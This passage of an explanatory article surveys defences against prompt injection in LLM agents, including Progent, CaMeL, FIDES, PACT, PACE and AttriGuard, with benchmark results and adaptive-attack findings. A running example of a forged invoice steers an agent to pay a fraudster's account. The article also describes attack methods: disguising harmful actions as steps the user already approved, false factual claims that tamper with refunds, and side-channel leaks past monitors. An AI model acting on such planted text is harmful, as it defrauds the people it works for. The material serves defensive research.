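      "account_number": { "not": { "const": "40718826" } }
    }
  },
  {
    "effect": "allow",
    "tool": "pay_invoice",
    "when": {
      "payee": { "const": "Harrow Print Ltd" },
      "amount": { "maximum": 5000 }
    }
  }
]
```

Progent applies `forbid` rules before `allow` rules and blocks any call that matches neither. A call with the false account number matches the `forbid` rule, so Progent blocks it and by default sends the model an explanation. A call with a slightly different company name matches neither rule, so Progent blocks that too.

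People write the general rules, which apply to every task. For each task, a language model drafts more rules from the user's request and the list of tools before the agent reads any outside material. In this example, the company would write the `forbid` rule, and the model would draft the `allow` rule from the clerk's request.

The company has to be careful with general rules that allow calls, because Progent checks them first, and once one of them allows a call, the rules for the task can't block it. If a general rule allowed payments to all the company's suppliers, planted text could trigger a payment to any of them during an unrelated task. If the general rules only forbid wrong account numbers, the rules for the task still determine whom the agent may pay.

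The agent may also need permissions that can't be predicted from the request. If the clerk asks it to carry out the tasks in an email, it has to read the email to find out which tools it needs. Progent therefore lets a language model propose policy changes as the agent works. Without seeing the latest tool result, which could contain planted text, the model first decides whether a change might be necessary. If so, it reads the result and drafts a new policy.

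A program called an SMT solver, which determines whether logical conditions can all hold at once, then compares the two policies. Let A(P) be the set of calls that the current policy allows and A(P′) the set that the proposed policy allows. Progent accepts the change automatically only if

$$A(P') \subseteq A(P)$$

This means the new policy allows nothing that the old one blocked. Any other change needs approval, either from a person or from a setting chosen in advance. Planted text therefore can't give the agent a new permission without approval, even if it completely deceives the model that drafts the policy.

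But planted text can still influence which existing permissions the agent keeps. Suppose the company has not written the `forbid` rule, and the drafted rule allows any account number because the clerk did not give one. After reading the false invoice, the model might propose allowing payments only to 55209134. The new policy permits fewer calls than the old one, so Progent accepts it automatically. The agent can now pay the fraudster but not Harrow Print. The guarantee still holds, because the old policy also allowed payments to 55209134. Shi and colleagues say that Progent can't stop attacks that stay within the permissions a task needs.

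*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that Progent's updates depend on a language model to ignore malicious instructions in tool results. The solver largely addresses this problem for new permissions, unless the company approves them all automatically, but not for changes like the one in the invoice example. The paper also notes that Progent checks only tool calls, so a false statement or link in the agent's reply to the clerk would get through.

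Shi and colleagues tested the approval settings on AgentDojo, where attacks succeeded 39.9% of the time without Progent. Rules drafted from the user's request and left unchanged reduced this to 2.5%. Letting the rules change, with every new permission approved automatically, reduced it to 1.0%, and having a person review the initial rules and each new permission reduced it to zero. Only 6% of the proposed changes needed approval, so the reviewer had relatively little to do. These results provide little evidence about a false invoice, because the attacks were planted instructions, and a policy can stop many of those by blocking calls that the task does not need.

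Progent's rules apply to one call at a time. A *Sapien* policy can compare values from different calls, and it specifies which sequences of calls the agent may make. The company could require a lookup in the supplier register before every payment. If planted text led the agent to skip the lookup, Sapien would block the payment, whatever account number the call contained.

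## Tracking where each value came from

A rule about account numbers works only if somebody has a list of the correct ones. A company can also restrict where a value may come from. Its software records the source of each value in a call, and blocks the call if an untrusted source supplied a value that determines where the money goes. The software has to keep this record outside the JSON object.

### The least trusted input

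The software labels each value when it first enters the system. *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses four levels of trust. Fixed values from trusted software rank highest, followed by the user's words, tool results, and then outside material such as web pages and emails.

A value that the software computes from other values takes the lowest label among them and keeps a list of all their sources. If τ is a value's trust level and O its set of sources, then for any operation f on values a and b:

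$$\tau(f(a,b)) = \min(\tau(a), \tau(b)), \qquad O(f(a,b)) = O(a) \cup O(b)$$

Suppose the clerk asks the agent to pay Harrow Print's invoice of 4180.00 minus a 200.00 credit listed in the company's own records. The result, 3980.00, gets the invoice's low label, and its list of sources includes both documents. Likewise, when the shared dinner bill is halved, the result keeps the label of the false correction.

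Ordinary computation can therefore lower a value's label but never raise it. If it could raise the label, an attacker could get a false number accepted just by having the agent add zero to it.

The company then decides which arguments must come from a trusted source. For instance, it could allow an outside web page to supply the body of an email but not the recipient.

### The invoice, field by field

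Suppose the company requires a trusted source for any argument that affects who gets paid or how much. This rule would apply to the call to pay Harrow Print's genuine March invoice as follows.

| Argument | Value | Source | Trusted source required? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `payee` | Harrow Print Ltd | Clerk's request | Yes | Allowed |
| `account_number` | 40718826 | Invoice | Yes | Blocked |
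| `amount` | 4180.00 | Invoice | Yes | Blocked |
| `reference` | HP-0317 | Invoice | No | Allowed |

Even the payee's name may come from two sources. The clerk wrote "Harrow Print", so the model may have taken "Ltd" from the invoice. A strict system would treat the full name as untrusted until it had matched the clerk's words to an entry in the supplier register.

The company can take the amount from the purchase order, but the account number is harder. The number in the table is correct, but the rule blocks it because a genuine invoice and a forged one are the same kind of source. If the company drops the requirement so the agent can do its job, the agent will also pay account 55209134.

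The number therefore has to come from a more trusted source. The clerk could type it into the request, though this is some of the work the agent was meant to save. The software could also take the number from the supplier register, but only if the clerk's request determines which entry it looks up. If the invoice determined the entry, planted text could name another supplier, and the register would return a genuine number for the wrong company.

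Fan and colleagues describe a way to keep the invoice's number and attach a certificate to it. A trusted procedure, such as a comparison with the supplier register, issues the certificate. It states which requirement the procedure has satisfied, which kinds of argument it covers, and the highest trust level it can give. The certified value then has the trust level

$$\min(\tau^{\max}, \tau_{\text{cert}}(s))$$

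where τ^max is the certificate's ceiling and τ_cert(s) is the level that procedure s can grant. The invoice stays on the list of sources, and the certificate does not make the number acceptable in any other role. With the register as the trusted procedure, 40718826 would get a certificate and 55209134 would not.

For a new supplier, only a person can vouch for the number. This helps if the clerk telephones Harrow Print, but if the clerk only compares the number on the screen with the one on the invoice, the system wrongly labels 55209134 as trusted. The same happens if the clerk pastes the invoice's text into the request, because these systems normally trust whatever the user types. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, point out that every labelling scheme depends on this first assignment of labels,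 and found it poorly specified in all the systems they surveyed.

### CaMeL: planning before reading

Labels are easy to track through a subtraction but much harder to track through a language model. Strictly speaking, everything the model writes after reading the invoice derives partly from the invoice, so the minimum rule would make even the payee untrusted. The same happens under Biba's integrity model, a computer security scheme from 1977, in which a program that reads untrusted data drops to that data's level and can no longer authorise anything important. An agent bound by this rule could not pay invoices after reading them.

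CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, avoids this by keeping the invoice away from the model that decides what to do. That model sees only the clerk's request and the available tools. It writes a short program, which might look like this in simplified form:

```python
invoice = find_file("Harrow Print invoice, March")
details = isolated_model(invoice, ["account_number", "amount", "reference"])

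pay_invoice(
    payee="Harrow Print Ltd",
    account_number=details.account_number,
    amount=details.amount,
    reference=details.reference,
)
```

An interpreter then runs the program line by line. At the second line it gives the invoice to another model, which can't call any tools and only returns the requested fields. The interpreter labels those fields with their source and who may read them, and carries the labels along as the program copies or combines values. Before it runs `pay_invoice`, it checks the labels against the company's policy.

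A sentence hidden in the invoice can't add a second payment, because the first model fixed the list of calls before any model read the invoice. The hidden sentence can still make the isolated model return 55209134. That number carries the invoice's label, so what happens next depends on the policy for `account_number`.

An agent that plans in advance completes fewer tasks. According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL's developers reported that it completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks under attack with OpenAI's o3 model, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. No attack within the system's scope succeeded, and the agent used about 2.8 times as many tokens. In *AttriGuard*, He, Zhu and colleagues (2026) also recorded no successful attacks, but they found a larger drop in completed tasks. Without an attack, CaMeL reduced the share of completed tasks from 57.6% to 38.0% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and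 from 59.8% to 37.0% with Llama 3.3 70B. Under one of the attacks, the average time per task with Gemini rose from 11 seconds to 165.

Under attack, the Gemini agent completed 42.5% of tasks with CaMeL and 42.7% without it. The loss nearly disappeared because the attacks also disrupted the undefended agent's work. A company that is rarely attacked would mostly see the larger loss that occurs without attacks.

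He and colleagues attribute the loss to the model having to plan without seeing the environment. If the clerk asks the agent to deal with whatever is in an email, no model can write the program before reading the email. CaMeL can ask the user to approve an action instead, but Narisetty and colleagues note that attackers can then try to deceive the user, and that people tire of approving actions. They consider such tasks the deepest open problem in the field.

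CaMeL's developers also demonstrated two ways for information to leak without passing through a labelled value. In the first, a program might fetch a web page once for every unit of a private number, so the site's owner could learn the number by counting the visits. In the second, an attacker may be able to trigger an error and learn something from whether the program stops. A system that only tracks how values pass from one variable to the next misses both leaks.

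### Labels on each argument

FIDES, a system from Costa and colleagues (2025), keeps two labels for each value and updates them as the agent works. One label records whether an outsider could have influenced the value, and could stop an invoice from supplying an account number. The other records who may see the value, and could stop the agent from emailing payroll data to Harrow Print. Narisetty and colleagues warn that the deployed form of FIDES treats a value as trusted if somebody forgot to set its label.

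It also matters whether the software checks a call as a whole or one argument at a time. Fan and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to summarise a web page and email the summary to their boss. In the proper call, the body comes from the page and the recipient comes from the user. In an attack, the recipient comes from the page too. A monitor that only checks whether the call contains any untrusted value can't tell these calls apart, so it has to block both or allow both.

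The PACT system gives each argument in a tool call a role and checks whether that role allows the argument's sources. The roles are target, command, credential, content, selector (which object to act on) and control (settings that change how the tool behaves). An account number is a target, so outside material can't supply it without a certificate.

Fan and colleagues count CaMeL and FIDES among the systems that judge each tool call as a whole. Whether CaMeL does so seems to depend on its policy. *Beyond Instruction Override* tested CaMeL with policies that required a trusted source for particular arguments, such as a recipient or an amount.

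When the researchers supplied the correct sources, PACT completed every legitimate task in their diagnostic tests and blocked every attack. On AgentDojo, where PACT had to infer roles and sources itself, it blocked every attack with the three strongest of five models. With PACT, those three models completed 38.1% to 46.4% of tasks, 8 to 16 percentage points more than with CaMeL.

The gap between the two tests probably comes from mistakes in the labels. On 20 real MCP tools, PACT assigned the right role 87.1% of the time and identified the right source 77.4%. If those mistakes were independent, both would be right for only about two-thirds of arguments. PACT uses the less trusted label when the correct one is unclear, so many of its mistakes should block legitimate calls instead of allowing attacks.

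PACT has to guess where each argument came from because the agent's model, unlike the planning model in CaMeL, reads everything and writes the whole call. PACT first looks for an exact match between an argument and its possible sources, then applies some rules, and finally uses a language model. Exact matching works well for eight digits copied from an invoice. But if a false statement in the invoice leads the model to treat the payment as urgent and choose today's date, exact matching can't trace the date to the invoice, because the date doesn't appear there.

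A monitor outside the model sees what the tools return and which call the model makes next, but not how untrusted text became an argument during the model's reasoning. Narisetty and colleagues regard this as the main obstacle to adding source tracking to an existing agent. CaMeL avoids the problem by giving all of the isolated model's output the same label as its input. This can make a value look less trusted than it is, but it doesn't require guessing how the model produced that value.

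*PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds a second check. The system freezes a call just before it runs and records a source for each argument. It then checks whether untrusted material could have influenced an unsafe action. Separately, it works out what the call would do and whether the user's request authorises that. The authority comes only from the request, so an invoice can't expand it, and it can include limits on the resource, budget and time. PACE also looks for sensitive values that the model has re-encoded, but it can miss those the model has paraphrased, translated or split up.

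Li and colleagues explain that a company shouldn't rely on reviewing a tool once, before installing it, because the values that would reveal a theft don't exist until the model calls the tool. They describe two email tools with identical code but different instructions in their descriptions. One instruction is to use a fixed template for the message, and the other is to copy a password from the context. A review of the code alone can't distinguish the tools, so it can't justify exempting either from later checks.

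In tests on eight benchmarks with three families of models, PACE had the lowest attack success rate, or tied for the lowest, in 76 of 79 comparisons. It lowered the agents' task completion rate by at most three percentage points. But the paper's proofs apply to a stricter version than the one tested. The tested version could run a call that the source check would have blocked if the authority check approved it. A test on 1,167 pairs of cases indicated that most of the security improvement came from the authority check, so these results are weaker evidence for source tracking.

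### Would the agent have made the call anyway?

AttriGuard, the system that He and colleagues built, doesn't label values at all. It tests whether the agent would still make a call if the outside text had less power to steer it. If p is the probability of the call in the actual context and p₀ its probability without that steering, the control effect is

$$\text{CE} = \log p - \log p_0$$

In an invented example, a sentence in an invoice raises the probability that an agent makes an extra payment from 0.1% to 90%. The control effect is ln(0.9/0.001), or about 6.8. If the agent has a 98% probability of making the payment the clerk requested, with or without the sentence, the effect for that call is zero.

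Commercial models don't usually reveal these probabilities, so AttriGuard estimates the effect by running the step again. A language model first rewrites the outside text. It turns JSON and similar structures into sentences, which should also weaken a half-filled payment record. It rewords instructions such as "you should" as reports of what the text says, and in the strictest setting it weakens any reasons for an action. The agent repeats the step with the rewritten text and the same record of earlier actions. If the agent makes an equivalent call, AttriGuard runs the original one. Otherwise AttriGuard blocks it. When the tool is the same but the arguments differ, another language model checks whether the call still fits the user's request.

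The agent still works from the original text, because rewriting can lose details the agent needs. In one test under attack, an agent that worked only from the rewritten text completed 54% of its tasks, compared with 67% under the normal design.

AttriGuard stopped every attack in a fixed set on AgentDojo. Without attacks, the share of tasks completed rose from 57.6% to 67.4% with Gemini and fell from 59.8% to 54.4% with Llama. Tasks took about three times as long as without a defence, but far less time than with CaMeL.

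This method would not catch the false account number, because the rewritten invoice still contains 55209134 and the agent would make the same payment in both runs. The AttriGuard paper excludes cases in which the user lets untrusted content fully determine a critical argument, and it removes 62 of 944 AgentDojo attack cases for this and similar reasons. AttriGuard is better suited to stopping a second payment that the clerk never requested.

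### Attacks on the task itself

*Beyond Instruction Override* tests several of these defences against task tampering, its term for an attack that changes the result of the task the user requested. In one case, an agent settles a dispute between a buyer and a seller. The order record authorises a refund of $899.99, but the buyer argues for $1,074.99 in their evidence. The agent is supposed to issue a refund, so the harmful call uses the expected tool and only the amount is wrong.

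The paper counts planted text as an attack if it is meant to influence a decision that its source has no authority to make. If the clerk tells the agent to pay the account in the supplier register, an invoice claiming that the register is out of date is an attack. But if the clerk tells the agent to take the account number from the invoice, a false number is misinformation from an authorised source, which the benchmark leaves out. The benchmark therefore doesn't test the hardest version of the Harrow Print fraud either.

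The researchers, most of them at Amazon, built 90 cases, of which 28 involve office work, 31 software projects and 31 marketplace disputes. They tested GLM-5, Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V3.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They ran each model on every case without an attack, then ran it 1,433 times with an attack. Each case had one attack that combined several arguments and up to 18 that each used a single kind of argument.

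The buyer might ask directly for the larger refund or cite a false policy. The buyer might also claim that a smaller refund would cause a chargeback, that the system can't process less, or that the displayed figure excludes a repair allowance and the authorised total is $1,074.99. Without a defence, direct requests succeeded 15.0% of the time, false rules 21.2%, and false statements about the current situation 18.6%.

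In a dispute over a used camera, a direct instruction in the seller's evidence to deny the refund worked on none of the five models. But a false claim that an authorised service centre had tested the camera and found no fault worked on three.

The table gives averages over the five models. Spotlighting marks where outside text begins and ends, and sandwiching repeats the user's request after each tool result. DRIFT's filter removes text that appears to conflict with the request, and the full version of DRIFT also checks each call against a plan. ARGUS allows a call that changes something only if the request, or evidence that doesn't look suspicious, supports it.

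| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed, under attack |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 17.0% | 95.3% | 83.7% |
| Spotlighting | 15.6% | 98.7% | 85.8% |
| Sandwiching | 10.4% | 98.5% | 89.4% |
| DRIFT, filter only | 6.6% | 98.0% | 93.3% |
| DRIFT, full | 7.0% | 88.9% | 83.4% |
| Progent | 15.4% | 74.9% | 65.0% |
| ARGUS | 9.8% | 78.9% | 69.8% |
| CaMeL | 1.3% | 13.3% | 13.9% |

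CaMeL allowed the fewest attacks, but under attack its agents completed only about a sixth as many tasks as agents without a defence. Stopping five-sixths of all work at random would have cut the attack success rate from 17.0% to about 2.8%. This comparison is rough, but it suggests that much of CaMeL's apparent protection came from its agents doing less.

Progent had little effect on these attacks. The difference from having no defence was 1.6 percentage points, and the uncertainty range included zero. A language model wrote Progent's rules from the user's request, which often didn't contain the right amount or recipient. A hand-written rule for Harrow Print's account number, as in the earlier example, could do better.

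The researchers also found that Progent and the full version of DRIFT together blocked 11 of the 173 harmful calls that GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 made. All 11 blocks came from checks on arguments rather than on the choice of tool.

DRIFT's filter gave the best balance in the table, but it was much better at catching requests than false facts. It completely removed 78% to 85% of the attacks that made a direct request, but only 26% to 34% of those that misstated the situation or the meaning of a figure. After filtering, direct requests succeeded 2.4% of the time, and false statements about the situation succeeded 12.1% of the time.

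A prompt that explained which sources to believe in each setting reduced attack success to 8.9%, and agents completed 99.3% of tasks when nobody was attacking. The researchers warn that this probably overstates the benefit, because the prompt stated the same principles they had used to build the cases. The result still suggests that labeling sources only as trusted or untrusted is too coarse. Harrow Print, for example, has authority over its own invoice reference but not over the company's payment limits. The paper recommends accepting each important argument only from a source with authority over it.

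The researchers tested their own adaptations of the defences, so the original CaMeL and Progent might perform differently. They did not test FIDES or adapt the attacks to the defences. They also used Claude to help write the cases, and two of the tested models were versions of Claude. Newer models might do better.

### An attacker who knows the defence

An attacker who can study a defence may find a way round it that a fixed set of attacks would miss. Narisetty and colleagues tested this on Progent, with the small open model Qwen2.5-7B acting as the agent and writing Progent's rules. Their planted text disguised the harmful action as a necessary step the user had already approved. They hoped the model would then permit that action when it updated the rules.

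The experiment used eight user tasks from each of three AgentDojo settings and was repeated three times. On average, ordinary attacks succeeded 25.8% of the time without Progent and 4.2% with it. The attack designed for Progent succeeded only 2.6% of the time, but the disguise may also have made the text less persuasive to the agent, so the low figure could be due to a weak attack rather than a strong defence. No attack worked in the office setting even without Progent, so only the other two settings can be used to judge the defence.

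Progent also reduced the share of tasks completed under ordinary attacks from 45.2% to 27.1% and required about 15 times as many model calls per task. The researchers work for LaunchSafe, which builds security tools for agents, and the study has not been peer-reviewed.

They say the next test should be an attack that uses only actions the agent already has permission to take. Task tampering is such an attack, and Progent hardly reduced it. The two results are consistent because Progent can block a tool the task doesn't need, even if the attacker knows how Progent works, but it can't reject a false amount unless its rules specify the right one.

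He and colleagues also tested a stronger attacker, which knew how each defence worked, saw which calls the defence blocked, and could try 200 versions of an attack on each of 61 cases. AttriGuard's failure rate rose from zero to 6.6% with Gemini and 9.8% with Llama. The three other defences they tested with Gemini failed between 29.5% and 82.0% of the time. All the successful attacks on AttriGuard got the agent to visit a particular website, which could look like a sensible step in many tasks.

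Li and colleagues ran a smaller test of this kind on PACE, and none of 30 attempts to go beyond the user's authority succeeded. With so few attempts, the true success rate could still be up to about 10%. None of the three adaptive tests included CaMeL.

### Training the model or restricting it

Researchers disagree about whether to train models to resist planted text or to restrict what they can do after reading it. Narisetty and colleagues favour restriction, because a model can't separate instructions from data the way a parameterised query does.

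They also cite experiments by Nasr and colleagues, who designed attacks for 12 published defences that rely on training, prompting or detection. Almost no attacks had succeeded against most of these defences in their original evaluations, but the new attacks beat most of them more than 90% of the time. They succeeded 96% of the time against Meta-SecAlign, a defence that relies on training.

Repeated attempts also make an attack more likely to succeed. In Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5, a model it has since replaced, attacks on coding agents succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If every attempt had the same independent 4.7% chance, a hundred attempts would succeed 99% of the time, so the model must have resisted some attacks consistently. But a fraudster can send many invoices, so a low success rate for a single attempt doesn't limit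 the total risk.

The case for training depends largely on how much useful work restrictions prevent. The table compares the share of tasks that agents completed with and without each defence. StruQ, SecAlign and Meta-SecAlign are training methods. He and colleagues tested them using models that the methods' developers had released.

| Defence | Model and test | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---:|---:|
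| CaMeL | o3, AgentDojo under attack | 84% | 77% |
| CaMeL | Gemini 2.5 Flash, AgentDojo | 57.6% | 38.0% |
| CaMeL | Five models, task-tampering cases | 95.3% | 13.3% |
| Progent | Qwen2.5-7B, AgentDojo under attack | 45.2% | 27.1% |
| Progent | Five models, task-tampering cases | 95.3% | 74.9% |
| StruQ | Llama 3 8B, part of AgentDojo | 35.3% | 17.6% |
| SecAlign | Llama 3 8B, part of AgentDojo | 35.3% | 23.5% |
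| Meta-SecAlign | Llama 3.3 70B, AgentDojo | 59.8% | 78.3% |

Training can have drawbacks too, as StruQ and SecAlign show. Meta-SecAlign's improvement came largely from fixing a different problem, the malformed tool calls that the original Llama model often wrote. In this comparison, 0.8% of the fixed attacks succeeded against Meta-SecAlign, but 24.6% did when He and colleagues let the attacker adapt. Against AttriGuard on the original Llama model, 9.8% of the adaptive attacks succeeded.

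Restriction has the stronger argument against a persistent attacker, but only for the values the policy covers. On the task-tampering cases, DRIFT's filter and even repeating the user's request stopped more attacks than Progent's automatically written rules. Training also covers the answer the clerk reads, which restrictions on actions leave out. CaMeL's developers explicitly exclude attacks whose only result is misleading text, such as a false summary of an invoice.

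A company can combine these approaches, and He and colleagues note that AttriGuard would also work with a trained model. Restrictions interfere less with predictable work. The agent pays Harrow Print in much the same way every month, so a model can write the plan before reading the invoice, and the account number can come from the supplier register. In a marketplace dispute, the agent has to read both sides' evidence before it can plan what to do, and CaMeL completed only 5.8% of those tasks.
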